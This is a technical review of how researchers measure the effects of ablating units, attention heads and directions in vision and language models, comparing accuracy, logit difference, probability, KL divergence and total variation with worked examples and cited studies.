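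Removing the 20 ski resort units lowered accuracy over all classes from 53.3% to 52.6%, an average that Bau and colleagues fairly describe as hardly affected. Losing ski resorts completely could account for at most 0.27 points of the fall, so more than half of it must have come from other classes. The units matter a great deal for ski resorts, but they evidently also help the model recognize other classes, as one would expect of units that detect snow and trees.

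In the reverse experiment, which kept only those 20 units in the layer, the network's accuracy was still 77.7% on ski resorts but fell to 2.1% over all classes.

When there are only ten classes, losing one noticeably lowers the average. Meyes and colleagues zeroed the units of a small network that read handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Ablating unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, about the drop expected from losing one digit out of ten, and the errors were mostly on the digit 1. Ablating unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and almost eliminated correct recognition of four digits (1, 4, 7 and 9). The results for each digit suggest that the units differ in kind, with unit 19 serving a single digit and unit 12 supplying something that several digits share. The overall figures show only that ablating unit 12 does more damage.

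Ablating unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. With around 1,000 images per digit, that gain is too large to be chance. The network may be labelling more images "5", whether or not they are fives, which would raise accuracy on real fives even if it had become no better at recognising them. Accuracy on a class counts only the images that belong to it, so it should be read alongside the number of other images that the network wrongly assigns to that class.

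Ablating one unit at a time can also miss a unit's contribution when another unit does the same job. When Meyes and colleagues ablated units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had classified correctly with either unit ablated alone. Measuring accuracy by class doesn't solve this, since a unit with a backup will look unimportant for every class.

### Removing objects from generated images

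A classifier outputs a label, so ablation can show only that one label replaced another. Image generators show the effects of ablation more directly. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the same numbers always give the same picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) ablated units in GANs that generate scenes such as churches and conference rooms. They used a separate network to label every pixel, then counted how many pixels of each kind of object disappeared.

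In the conference rooms, ablating 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people, and ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or windows. Ablating the units most responsible for tables and chairs made these objects smaller and sparser but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN can't leave chairs out because they are what make a room a conference room. But many more units might draw chairs, or later layers might restore them, and a count of missing pixels can't distinguish between these explanations.

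The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues repeated this with trees in pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had stood in front of one, the GAN drew the wall and windows behind it. Accuracy can't measure this change because there is no right answer to compare the picture with. The measure is instead the distance from the original picture, broken down by kind of object. That breakdown is only as accurate as the network that labels the pixels, which was mediocre on objects in general but probably does better on trees than on most things.

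Generated pictures can also improve after an ablation. In *GAN Dissection*, people looked through sample images and picked out 20 units associated with visible flaws. Ablating these units lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time. The test used images that strongly activated the faulty units, so the average picture would presumably improve less.

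### Whether networks need selective units

In later work, Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablating a unit can test what happens when a network loses something it was trained to rely on, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. So they trained new networks with an extra loss term that penalised or rewarded selectivity.

Penalising selectivity did not harm accuracy, up to a point. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a CIFAR-10 network, cutting selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

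This is strong evidence that a classifier can work well without very selective units. It doesn't contradict the class-level results, because a retrained network can learn another way to recognise bedrooms. The bed unit still contributes much of AlexNet's ability to recognise them, which matters to anyone trying to understand that particular network. Leavitt and Morcos also judge their networks by overall accuracy, which would hide losses in some classes offset by gains in others, as it did in the original dispute.

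Both of them later worked on *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, which gives selective units a larger role. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed more and more channels from ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, starting either with the most selective or at random. Random removal did more damage in the early and middle layers, while removing the selective channels did more in the last group of layers. The depth of a unit therefore seems to matter a good deal, and a correlation pooled over a whole network mixes layers where selectivity is related to damage in different ways.

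Ranadive and colleagues also repeated the ablations at different points in training. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then declined. Ablating selective channels did the most harm during that early period. The network learned less well when the researchers suppressed selectivity from the start, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. They conclude that the selective units in the early layers of a finished network are mostly remnants of early training.

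### Classes and concepts in vision transformers

Recent work has moved from channels to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Reporting effects by class or concept is now common. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet, with face-selective units clustered together. Suppressing the most face-selective units impaired face recognition, while suppressing units selective for bodies, scenes or objects left it almost intact. These other selective units are a stricter comparison than random units because they also respond strongly to something.

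*From Concepts to Components* (2025) picks three attention heads for each ImageNet label and scales their output down, through zero (an ordinary ablation) to the negative of its normal value. Accuracy on the target label fell rapidly to nearly zero, while accuracy on the full test set mostly held up. For some labels, accuracy on other labels also fell, which the paper tentatively attributes to similar classes sharing heads. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that ablating the circuits it identified for particular concepts in three vision transformers caused an average fall of 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for ablating equal numbers of random nodes.

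A neuron's selectivity still doesn't prove that it is important. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studies neurons that respond to speckle, the grainy noise in radar images, in a vision transformer that reconstructs images. Resetting 36 speckle-selective neurons to their noise-free activations, a form of activation patching, didn't improve the reconstruction.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) divides images into groups rather than classes and reports accuracy on the worst group. It ablates directions in the activation space of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A second network had learned to identify these directions. One ablation, in layer 5, raised overall accuracy from 68.81% to 70.07% and worst-group accuracy from 22.43% to 36.6%. Another, in layer 1, raised overall accuracy slightly more, to 70.26%, but lowered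 worst-group accuracy to 19.16%. Choosing by overall accuracy would favor the layer 1 ablation, which hurts the worst group. The layer 5 result is the best of 36 settings, so some of its 14-point gain may be luck, though ablating random directions in that layer left worst-group accuracy unchanged.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, also compared subgroups within a class. They used CLIP to classify people into 42 occupations, then ablated four attention heads that seemed to carry information about gender by replacing each head's output with its average. Overall accuracy went from 64.30% to 64.72%, but accuracy on doctors rose by 7.6 points and accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4. The gain on doctors came mostly from women. Before the ablation, CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses and only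 13.4% as doctors. Afterwards, it labelled 55.3% as nurses and 29.6% as doctors, while the figures for male doctors hardly changed.

The ablation barely changes overall accuracy, but sorting the answers by class and gender suggests fairly clearly that the heads had been pushing the model towards "nurse" for women in medical settings. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in the evidence. They chose the thresholds for selecting heads by searching 2,400 combinations for the one that most reduced gender bias without lowering accuracy, and they ran the search on the same images they used to report the result. Ablating random heads from the same layers had no effect on the bias, but those heads had not been chosen by a similar search. The change for female doctors is probably too large for the search alone to have produced it. Choosing the heads on half of the images and measuring the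 effect on the other half would settle the question.

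## The scores of chosen answers in language models

A language model scores tens of thousands of tokens before it outputs one. Researchers who ablate part of a model often track the scores of only one or two of these tokens, usually the right answer and a plausible wrong one. They can do this in several ways, which sometimes rank the same two ablations in opposite orders.

### Three tokens and five measures

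Many experiments use prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the". Ablations A and B each remove a different component.

| | Original model | Ablation A | Ablation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of "Mary", "John", "the" | 12, 9, 6 | 10, 9, 6 | 4, 1, 6 |
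| Logit difference ("Mary" minus "John") | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.05 | −0.33 | −2.13 |
| Rank of "Mary" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model's answer | "Mary" (correct) | "Mary" (correct) | "the" (wrong) |

The logit difference is also the difference between the two log-probabilities. The softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit, and that amount cancels:

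$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}.$$

Going by logit difference, only ablation A had an effect. Going by accuracy, only ablation B did.

Ablation A lowers the odds of "Mary" against "John" from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but "Mary" still ranks first, so neither rank nor accuracy changes. If a researcher then ablates another component and this also lowers the logit for "Mary" by 2, the answer becomes "John". Someone who recorded only accuracy would probably conclude that only the second component contributed to the answer "Mary".

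Ablation B lowers the logits of both names by 8. Perhaps the component signaled that a name should come next. The logit for "Mary" still exceeds the logit for "John" by as much as before, but the model no longer outputs either name. A researcher studying how the model chooses between the names might reasonably ignore this component, but it matters for studying whether the model can still finish the sentence. Measured accuracy also depends on the test format, since a multiple-choice test that compares only "Mary" with "John" would mark the model correct under ablation B.

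The probability of "Mary" falls after both ablations, but that number alone doesn't show which tokens became more likely. After ablation A, most of the lost probability goes to "John", and after ablation B, nearly all of it goes to "the".

Probability also can't rise much when it is already close to 1. Subtracting 2 from the original logit for "Mary" lowers its probability by 23 percentage points, but adding 2 raises it by only 4. A component that opposes the right answer therefore looks much less important when ablated than one that supports it equally strongly. Log-probability has the same problem near certainty. Subtracting 2 from the logit for "Mary" lowers its log-probability by 0.28 in the original model but by 1.89 after ablation B, when another answer already scores higher.

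### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several measures, since each takes very little extra compute once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

Their main reason is that it suits the way these models add things up. Since the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, apart from the final rescaling, the logit difference is too. If $h_c$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the last position, and $w_{\text{Mary}}$ and $w_{\text{John}}$ are the columns of $W_U$ for the two names, then

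$$\text{logit difference} = \sum_c h_c\cdot(w_{\text{Mary}}-w_{\text{John}}).$$

A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 always raises the logit difference between "Mary" and that name by 1, but its effect on probability depends on all the other components. The logit difference also reflects contributions too small to change the answer, and it excludes the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally.

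Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the alternative metrics with GPT-2 medium, a small language model, completing a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower. As they patched one layer after another, the rank of the right answer changed sharply near layer 15 and little elsewhere. A modest rise in the logit difference near layer 17 produced a large jump in probability. After that layer, the log-probability levelled off because the right answer was already the top choice. They still consider accuracy useful for confirming a finished explanation, when the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

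Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a weakness of the logit difference. It can change because the right answer's logit changed or because the wrong answer's did. In their patching experiments, the model starts out favoring the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can push the scores closer together and look like an improvement. In an ablation, the same kind of damage lowers the difference instead of raising it. If an ablation halved all three logits in the example, the difference would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the component would appear to support "Mary" in particular. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend also checking the individual logits or log-probabilities.

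Two papers from 2026 add safeguards. *Test, then Route*, which studies how models follow conditional rules, counts a changed answer only if the two permitted labels still have a combined probability of at least 0.30. Ablation B would fail that test because it leaves the two names with a combined probability of only 0.12. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which studies how models count characters, compares the right answer with the two most probable wrong tokens. It separately records the difference in probability between the right answer and the model's actual prediction.

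A simpler version would compare "Mary" with whichever wrong token scores highest. This gives 3 for the original model, 1 for ablation A and −2 for ablation B, so it detects both kinds of damage. But the comparison token can change from one ablation to the next, and then the effects of different components are no longer additive.

### Evidence from patching

The best-known comparisons of these measures used activation patching, so their exact results may not hold for ablation. The measures' arithmetic weaknesses still apply, because the measures are calculated only from the final scores, whatever value the researcher put in the component's place.

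Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested Meng and colleagues' proposal that the important step in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts happens in the middle feedforward blocks, as the model processes the last token of the subject (the end of "Eiffel Tower", for example). They corrupted the subject either by swapping in a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", or by adding random noise to the vectors that represent it. They then restored the original feedforward activations at one token position and five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Finally, they divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

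| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is swapped, the last token looks dominant by probability but only slightly ahead by logit difference. When noise is used, the two measures give opposite orders. Probability likely exaggerates the contrast because it grows roughly exponentially with the logit while the answer is still unlikely, so a somewhat larger effect on the logit becomes a much larger effect on probability. These results make the original claim look weaker than the probabilities alone suggest, but they don't refute it.

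Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small are known to do this on the "John and Mary" task. In the corrupted runs with a swapped name, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. By their criterion, a head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to stand out from the rest. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, so they would have missed it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the right name fell to 0.0005, and neither head stood out. They could still detect both heads with the logit difference.

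In an ablation, the problem occurs at the high end of the scale instead. The original model usually gives the right answer a high probability, so removing a head that opposes that answer can raise the probability only slightly.

A large change in the logit difference can leave almost every answer the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, patched a single direction in a feedforward layer of GPT-2 small, again on the "John and Mary" task. They took the replacement value from a matching sentence with the first two names swapped. This cut the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but the model gave the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases.

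They argue that the logit difference is the better measure here. Before the patch, the average difference was about 3.5, which makes the right name 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Halving the difference still leaves the right name much more probable. But models often spread a task across several components, and three with effects of this size would together reverse the preference. This is a good reason not to dismiss a component just because the answers stayed the same.

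Yet they also conclude that this effect was an illusion. Patching the entire layer, which includes the direction, raised the logit difference by 8% and changed no answers. The direction combines two parts. The first differs between the two sentences, but the layer's output matrix discards it. The second can influence the output but hardly varies in normal use. Patching along the direction transfers the variation in the first part to the second, which creates a signal that the layer doesn't normally send. When they removed the first part, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

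The logit difference accurately measured the patch's effect, but that effect was a poor guide to what the layer normally does. Neither the logit difference nor the low rate of changed answers revealed this, since a component with a real but partial role could easily produce the same values for both.

The two measures also disagreed for a direction in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Patching it lowered the logit difference by 111.5% on average, so the average preference reversed, but the model gave the wrong name in only 45.1% of cases. Large reversals on some sentences can outweigh smaller effects on others, and the model may sometimes have given neither name.

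### Ablations on very easy and very hard tasks

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed single attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured performance on two tasks. In the first, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. The second task was addition, on which it scored 0.0%.

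Accuracy on the addition task can't fall any further, so it can't show damage. Accuracy on the copying task is near perfect and could show a large effect, but it hides considerable uncertainty in the model's answers. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, a typical probability of about 0.44. The right word nearly always ranked first but often had less than half the probability, so its probability could fall a lot without changing its rank.

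Huang used half of the copying examples to pick the five heads whose ablation did the most damage, then measured those heads on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. A drop of 0.412 would lower a probability of 0.44 to about 0.29. Huang's figures also imply that the same ablations lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 on addition, where accuracy was already zero, so the heads seem to matter for more than copying. Their effect was larger on copying than on addition, but a larger run gave only weak evidence that this gap was bigger than it would be for random heads.

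The effect of an ablation can also be measured by the logit of the right answer alone. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recommends this logit and accuracy as more reliable measures than loss. Xu ablated groups of heads that tend to be active together and compared the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. In Pythia 1B, the effect on loss was 1.95 standard deviations from the random groups' average, while the effect on the right answer's logit was 52.5 standard deviations from it.

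Xu's explanation is that later layers partly make up for the missing heads, which protects the loss but not the logit. There are at least two other possible explanations. The ablation may have lowered most of the logits together, which has no effect on the probabilities. Alternatively, the five random groups may have had almost identical effects on the logit, so that even a modest difference came out as many standard deviations. Xu gives this last explanation for a similarly extreme result on loss in another model.

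The first possibility is easy to check, because adding the loss to the right answer's logit gives the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. In one of Xu's tests on the model OLMo 1B, the logit fell by 1.57 and the loss rose by 1.85. The denominator's logarithm therefore rose by 0.28, so the right answer lost probability to other tokens. This is convincing evidence of damage to the right answer, whereas a fall in the logit without a matching rise in loss would be much weaker evidence.

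### Learning from examples in the prompt

The choice of measure has also affected the larger question of how language models learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Researchers have linked this ability, called in-context learning, to two kinds of attention head.

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. A function vector head carries a summary of a task. After a prompt such as "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", its output contains something like the instruction to give the opposite. If researchers add the combined output of such heads to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model will often do the task.

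*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made the case for induction heads using what Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call the token-loss difference. This is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A model that uses earlier text well should predict later tokens better, so its difference should be larger. Yin and Steinhardt compared this measure with few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after a few worked examples (ten in their tests).

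They scored every head in 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on how strongly it behaved like an induction head and like a function vector head. Then they ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads of each kind by replacing each head's output with its average. Many heads score fairly high on both scales, so when they ablated induction heads they spared the strongest function vector heads, and vice versa.

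Ablating function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than ablating induction heads did. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads had about as little effect on accuracy as ablating random heads. But in models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had the larger effect on the token-loss difference, though the gap shrank as the models grew. When function vector heads were not spared, ablating induction heads also reduced few-shot accuracy noticeably. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies had attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads of both kinds.

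So function vector heads matter more for answering questions from examples, at least in the larger models. The comparison somewhat favors these heads, because Yin and Steinhardt identify them by how much they restore the probability of the right answer when the examples in a prompt are mislabelled, which is close to what few-shot accuracy measures. They identify induction heads by where the heads attend in repeated random text. Choosing and testing the heads on different tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Few-shot accuracy may also miss induction heads' contributions when they are too small to change an answer.

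Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in three 3-billion-parameter models. One had a standard design, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. The split between the two measures was the same in all three. Ablating induction heads changed both measures more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, at least when the researchers ablated a larger share of the heads.

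They also measured the loss at each position in the text, which helps to explain the split. Ablating function vector heads raised the loss early on, and the increase then stayed roughly level, so taking the difference between early and late loss largely cancels it. Ablating induction heads raised the loss less at first, but the increase grew as the text went on.

Suppose the loss is 3.2 at token 50 and 2.8 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If ablating function vector heads adds 0.5 to both, the difference is still 0.4. If ablating induction heads adds 0.1 to the first and 0.3 to the second, the difference falls to 0.2. Yet the model predicts token 500 worse without its function vector heads, with a loss of 3.3, than without its induction heads, with a loss of 3.1. Kapl and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the standard model, where induction heads mattered more for the token-loss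 difference but function vector heads mattered more for predicting late tokens. In the other two models, induction heads eventually mattered more for late tokens as well.

The token-loss difference can rise even when a model gets worse at every position, if loss increases more on early tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. Some of that increase may come from worse predictions of early tokens.

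Not all function vector heads support the right answer, either. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied candidate heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Some heads ("writers") supported the right label, and others ("cancellers") opposed it. In the smallest model, on one set of rules, zeroing the writers lowered the average logit difference by 0.25 and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both left it unchanged, so anyone who ablated only the whole group would have concluded that these heads had no effect.

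On a second set of rules, zeroing both groups in the same model lowered the average logit difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy from 55.6% to 64.0%. Wang points out that the average reflects the size of each change, while accuracy depends only on which label scores higher. A few large losses can therefore lower the average even when many small gains correct answers. When Wang replaced the writers' outputs with their averages, the logit difference on these rules fell in all three models, but accuracy rose by 4.0 to 8.8 points.

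The higher accuracy may not mean that the models got better at using the examples. The rules in this set depend on whether the two numbers add up to a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7. If Wang drew the numbers and divisors evenly, the sum was not a multiple in about 71% of prompts, so a model that always gave the more common label would have beaten every score Wang reports for this set. An ablation that pushed the models towards that label would raise accuracy, while confident mistakes on prompts with the other label could still lower the average logit difference. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would show whether this happened.

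## Shifts in the whole output distribution

Researchers can compare the probabilities that the original and ablated models assign to every token in the vocabulary. This comparison includes changes that the scores of one right and one wrong answer leave out. It also works on any text because it needs no answer key.

### KL divergence and total variation

Let $p_i$ be the original model's probability for token $i$, and $q_i$ the ablated model's. The two most common measures are

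$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|.$$

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. It is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no tokens in common. KL divergence is also 0 when the distributions match, but it has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms.

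| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| After ablation | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Total variation | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence | 0.014 nats | 0.036 nats |
| Most probable token | changes | stays the same |

In both cases, 0.08 of the probability moves from the first token to the second. KL is more than twice as large in case B because it depends on proportional changes. The second token's probability more than doubles in case B but rises by only a fifth in case A. Yet only case A produces a token flip. KL also depends on which model comes first, so swapping $p$ and $q$ in case B gives 0.048 nats instead of 0.036.

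Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the margin in probability. The old top token's loss and the new one's gain must add up to at least the margin, and neither can be larger than the total variation. The margin in case A is 0.10, so a total variation of 0.05 can be enough. In case B the margin is 0.85, so a total variation below 0.425 cannot change the top token.

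### Scoring both models on the same text

If the two models generate text freely, their outputs may diverge at the first token flip, and after that they are predicting from different contexts. Teacher forcing avoids this by giving both models the same fixed text. At each position, the researcher records both models' probabilities for the next token, then continues with the actual next token in the text, whatever either model would have chosen. The researcher then averages KL and total variation over all positions and calculates the token-flip rate as the share of positions where the models' most likely next tokens differ.

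In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used this method on ablated attention heads. They had the original model write 100-token answers to a range of prompts, scored the ablated model on those answers, and called the average KL "behaviour divergence". They tested whether "synergistic" heads, which carry information available only from several heads together, matter more than others. KL rose faster when they ablated heads from most to least synergistic than when they ablated them in random order.

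They treat KL as a stand-in for performance, which is a substantial assumption. Accuracy on mathematics problems did fall most when they disturbed the synergistic heads, but they did this by adding random noise to the heads' weights, not by ablating the heads. The synergistic heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, so some of the effect on KL or accuracy may come from their depth in the model.

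The choice of fixed text also affects the number of token flips for a given KL. When Felicio had chat models continue raw Wikipedia excerpts, some got stuck repeating themselves, and the number fell about tenfold. Felicio discarded those texts. Rounding affects the flip count too. With outputs stored at 16 bits, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and these ties accounted for most of the flips when the disturbance was very small.

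### Token flips per unit of total variation

Felicio measured how KL and total variation relate to token flips in 802 altered copies of 19 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration were three ways of rounding weights, three ways of deleting individual weights, rounding the stored attention values, adding random noise to the weights, and removing whole layers. The fixed texts came from five collections, including mathematics problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles.

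Token flips followed total variation closely. The median ratio of the flip rate to total variation was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.08 usually means that about 8% of first choices changed. The ratio was higher on Wikipedia text (1.21) than on mathematics problems (1.00).

The definition of total variation does not require this. The rule about margins allows many more flips than Felicio observed, and probability can also move without causing any. Felicio attributes the result to two effects that roughly offset each other. Near-ties are more common than wide margins, which raises the number of flips, but some of the probability moves between tokens that were never close to being the top choice, which adds to total variation without causing flips. Adding random noise to the original models' logits reproduced the observed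 ratios to within about 4% on average.

This explanation assumes that an alteration behaves like random noise, which an ablation may not do. At near-tied positions, the alterations in the study narrowed the gap between the top two tokens about half the time (50.4%). But removing a head that supports the right name on "John and Mary" prompts should nearly always narrow the gap. By Felicio's approximation, the same total variation would produce about twice as many flips if every shift narrowed the gap, and almost none if every shift widened it. A ratio far from one might therefore indicate that a component pushes the model's choices in a consistent direction.

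### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

Suppose an alteration shifts the logits by a small amount $\varepsilon$. A token flips only where the gap between the top two logits is smaller than the shift, so doubling $\varepsilon$ roughly doubles the number of flips. It also doubles total variation. But it quadruples KL. If $\delta_i$ is the proportional change in token $i$'s probability, so that $q_i=p_i(1+\delta_i)$, then

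$$\mathrm{KL}=-\sum_i p_i\log(1+\delta_i)\approx-\sum_i p_i\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\delta_i^2=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\delta_i^2.$$

The first sum is zero because the probabilities still add up to one. Each $\delta_i$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so KL grows as $\varepsilon^2$, and flips grow as the square root of KL. An ablation with half the KL of another should cause about 71% as many flips.

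Felicio fitted the exponent separately for 52 combinations of model and text and got values from 0.459 to 0.578, close to the predicted 0.5. The relationship held well up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. Above that, KL increasingly underpredicted the number of flips. When Felicio rounded weights to 2 bits, KL reached 8 to 18 nats and nearly every token flipped, so the square-root relationship no longer applied. Total variation still predicted flips to within about 25%.

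### Averaging KL over a text

The square root also makes average KL hard to compare between texts. Suppose two texts both have an average KL of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1. In the second, a quarter of the tokens have a KL of 0.04 and the rest have zero, so the square root is 0.2 for that quarter and averages 0.05 over the whole text. The second text should therefore have about half as many flips as the first.

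Felicio measures this effect by dividing the average of the square roots by the square root of the average. This ratio is 1 for the first text and 0.5 for the second. It was 0.75 for ordinary Wikipedia text and 0.38 for the mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Across all the models and texts, the number of flips per unit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ varied more than fourfold.

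To see how often this would mislead someone, Felicio compared pairs of altered models whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the model with more flips had the lower score.

| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

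KL is therefore a safe way to rank compressed versions of one model on one text. I would not assume the same holds for ablations without checking, because ablations may differ more in how they spread their effects.

Ablating a head that matters on only a few tokens may produce the same average KL divergence as ablating one that slightly affects every token, while changing the model's top-ranked token far less often.

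### Predictions fixed in advance

Felicio registered predictions for two tests before any of the data existed. The first test used a new kind of text, Python code, with eight of the same models. The square-root exponent and the ratio of flips to total variation fell within the predicted ranges for all eight, although the range for the ratio was wide (0.76 to 1.29). The measured ratios were between 0.98 and 1.05.

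The three other predictions, all about KL, did badly. The first was that every kind of alteration would give about the same number of flips at a given KL, to within 5.5%. It failed for all eight models, with deviations as large as 43%, though the criterion was demanding and only 38% of the earlier results would have met it. The other two predictions concerned the conversion from KL to flips. One failed for five models and the other for four. In a comparison that Felicio had not registered, the typical deviation between kinds of alteration on code was 7.5% using KL and 2.7% using total variation.

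The second test used three new models and included compressed versions that people use in practice. The exponent held in all 12 combinations of model and text, and the ratio of flips to total variation was in the expected band for 37 of the 38 compressed versions. But on code the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Granite's miss is trivial, but Mistral-Nemo's is more serious because its ratios also varied more than predicted on two of the four texts.

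Layer removal was the only clear ablation among the nine alterations and the only one to deviate reliably in the main study. At the same KL, it caused about 5.5% fewer token flips than the other alterations, which Felicio links to a smaller shift in the gap between the top two tokens. The deviation is small and rests on only 24 of the 802 copies, and removing a whole layer is much cruder than ablating one head. The study gives good reason to report total variation alongside KL, but weaker reason to expect a ratio of 1.05 in an ablation experiment.

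### The original model's predictions as labels

Instead of the token that actually comes next, a researcher can use the original model's whole distribution as the target for the loss. Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, use the standard identity

$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The left side is the loss against the original model's predictions. The first term on the right depends only on the original model, so an ablation can change this loss only by changing the KL term.

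With this target, improvements no longer cancel damage. In the earlier example, the probability of one correct token fell from 0.5 to 0.25 and that of another rose from 0.25 to 0.5, leaving the average loss unchanged. If a single alternative token holds the remaining probability in each case, the KL values are 0.144 and 0.131 nats, which average 0.137. But this means the second change also adds to the new loss, even though it improved the prediction.

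Kangaslahti and colleagues checked how closely the two kinds of loss agree. They took small models trained to imitate larger ones and replaced the small models' layers with the large models' corresponding layers, in every possible combination. KL from the large model correlated strongly with perplexity on Wikipedia text, at 0.981 for one pair of models and 0.955 for another. But these combinations covered the whole range from the small model to the large one, so these correlations don't show that the two losses would agree about the effect of ablating a single attention head.

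### KL in automated circuit discovery

KL also serves as a criterion for deciding which parts of a model to keep. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by removing connections between components. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it patches in the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. If $G$ is the original model, $H$ the network so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the network without the connection, ACDC removes the connection permanently when

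$$\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets how much extra divergence is acceptable, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

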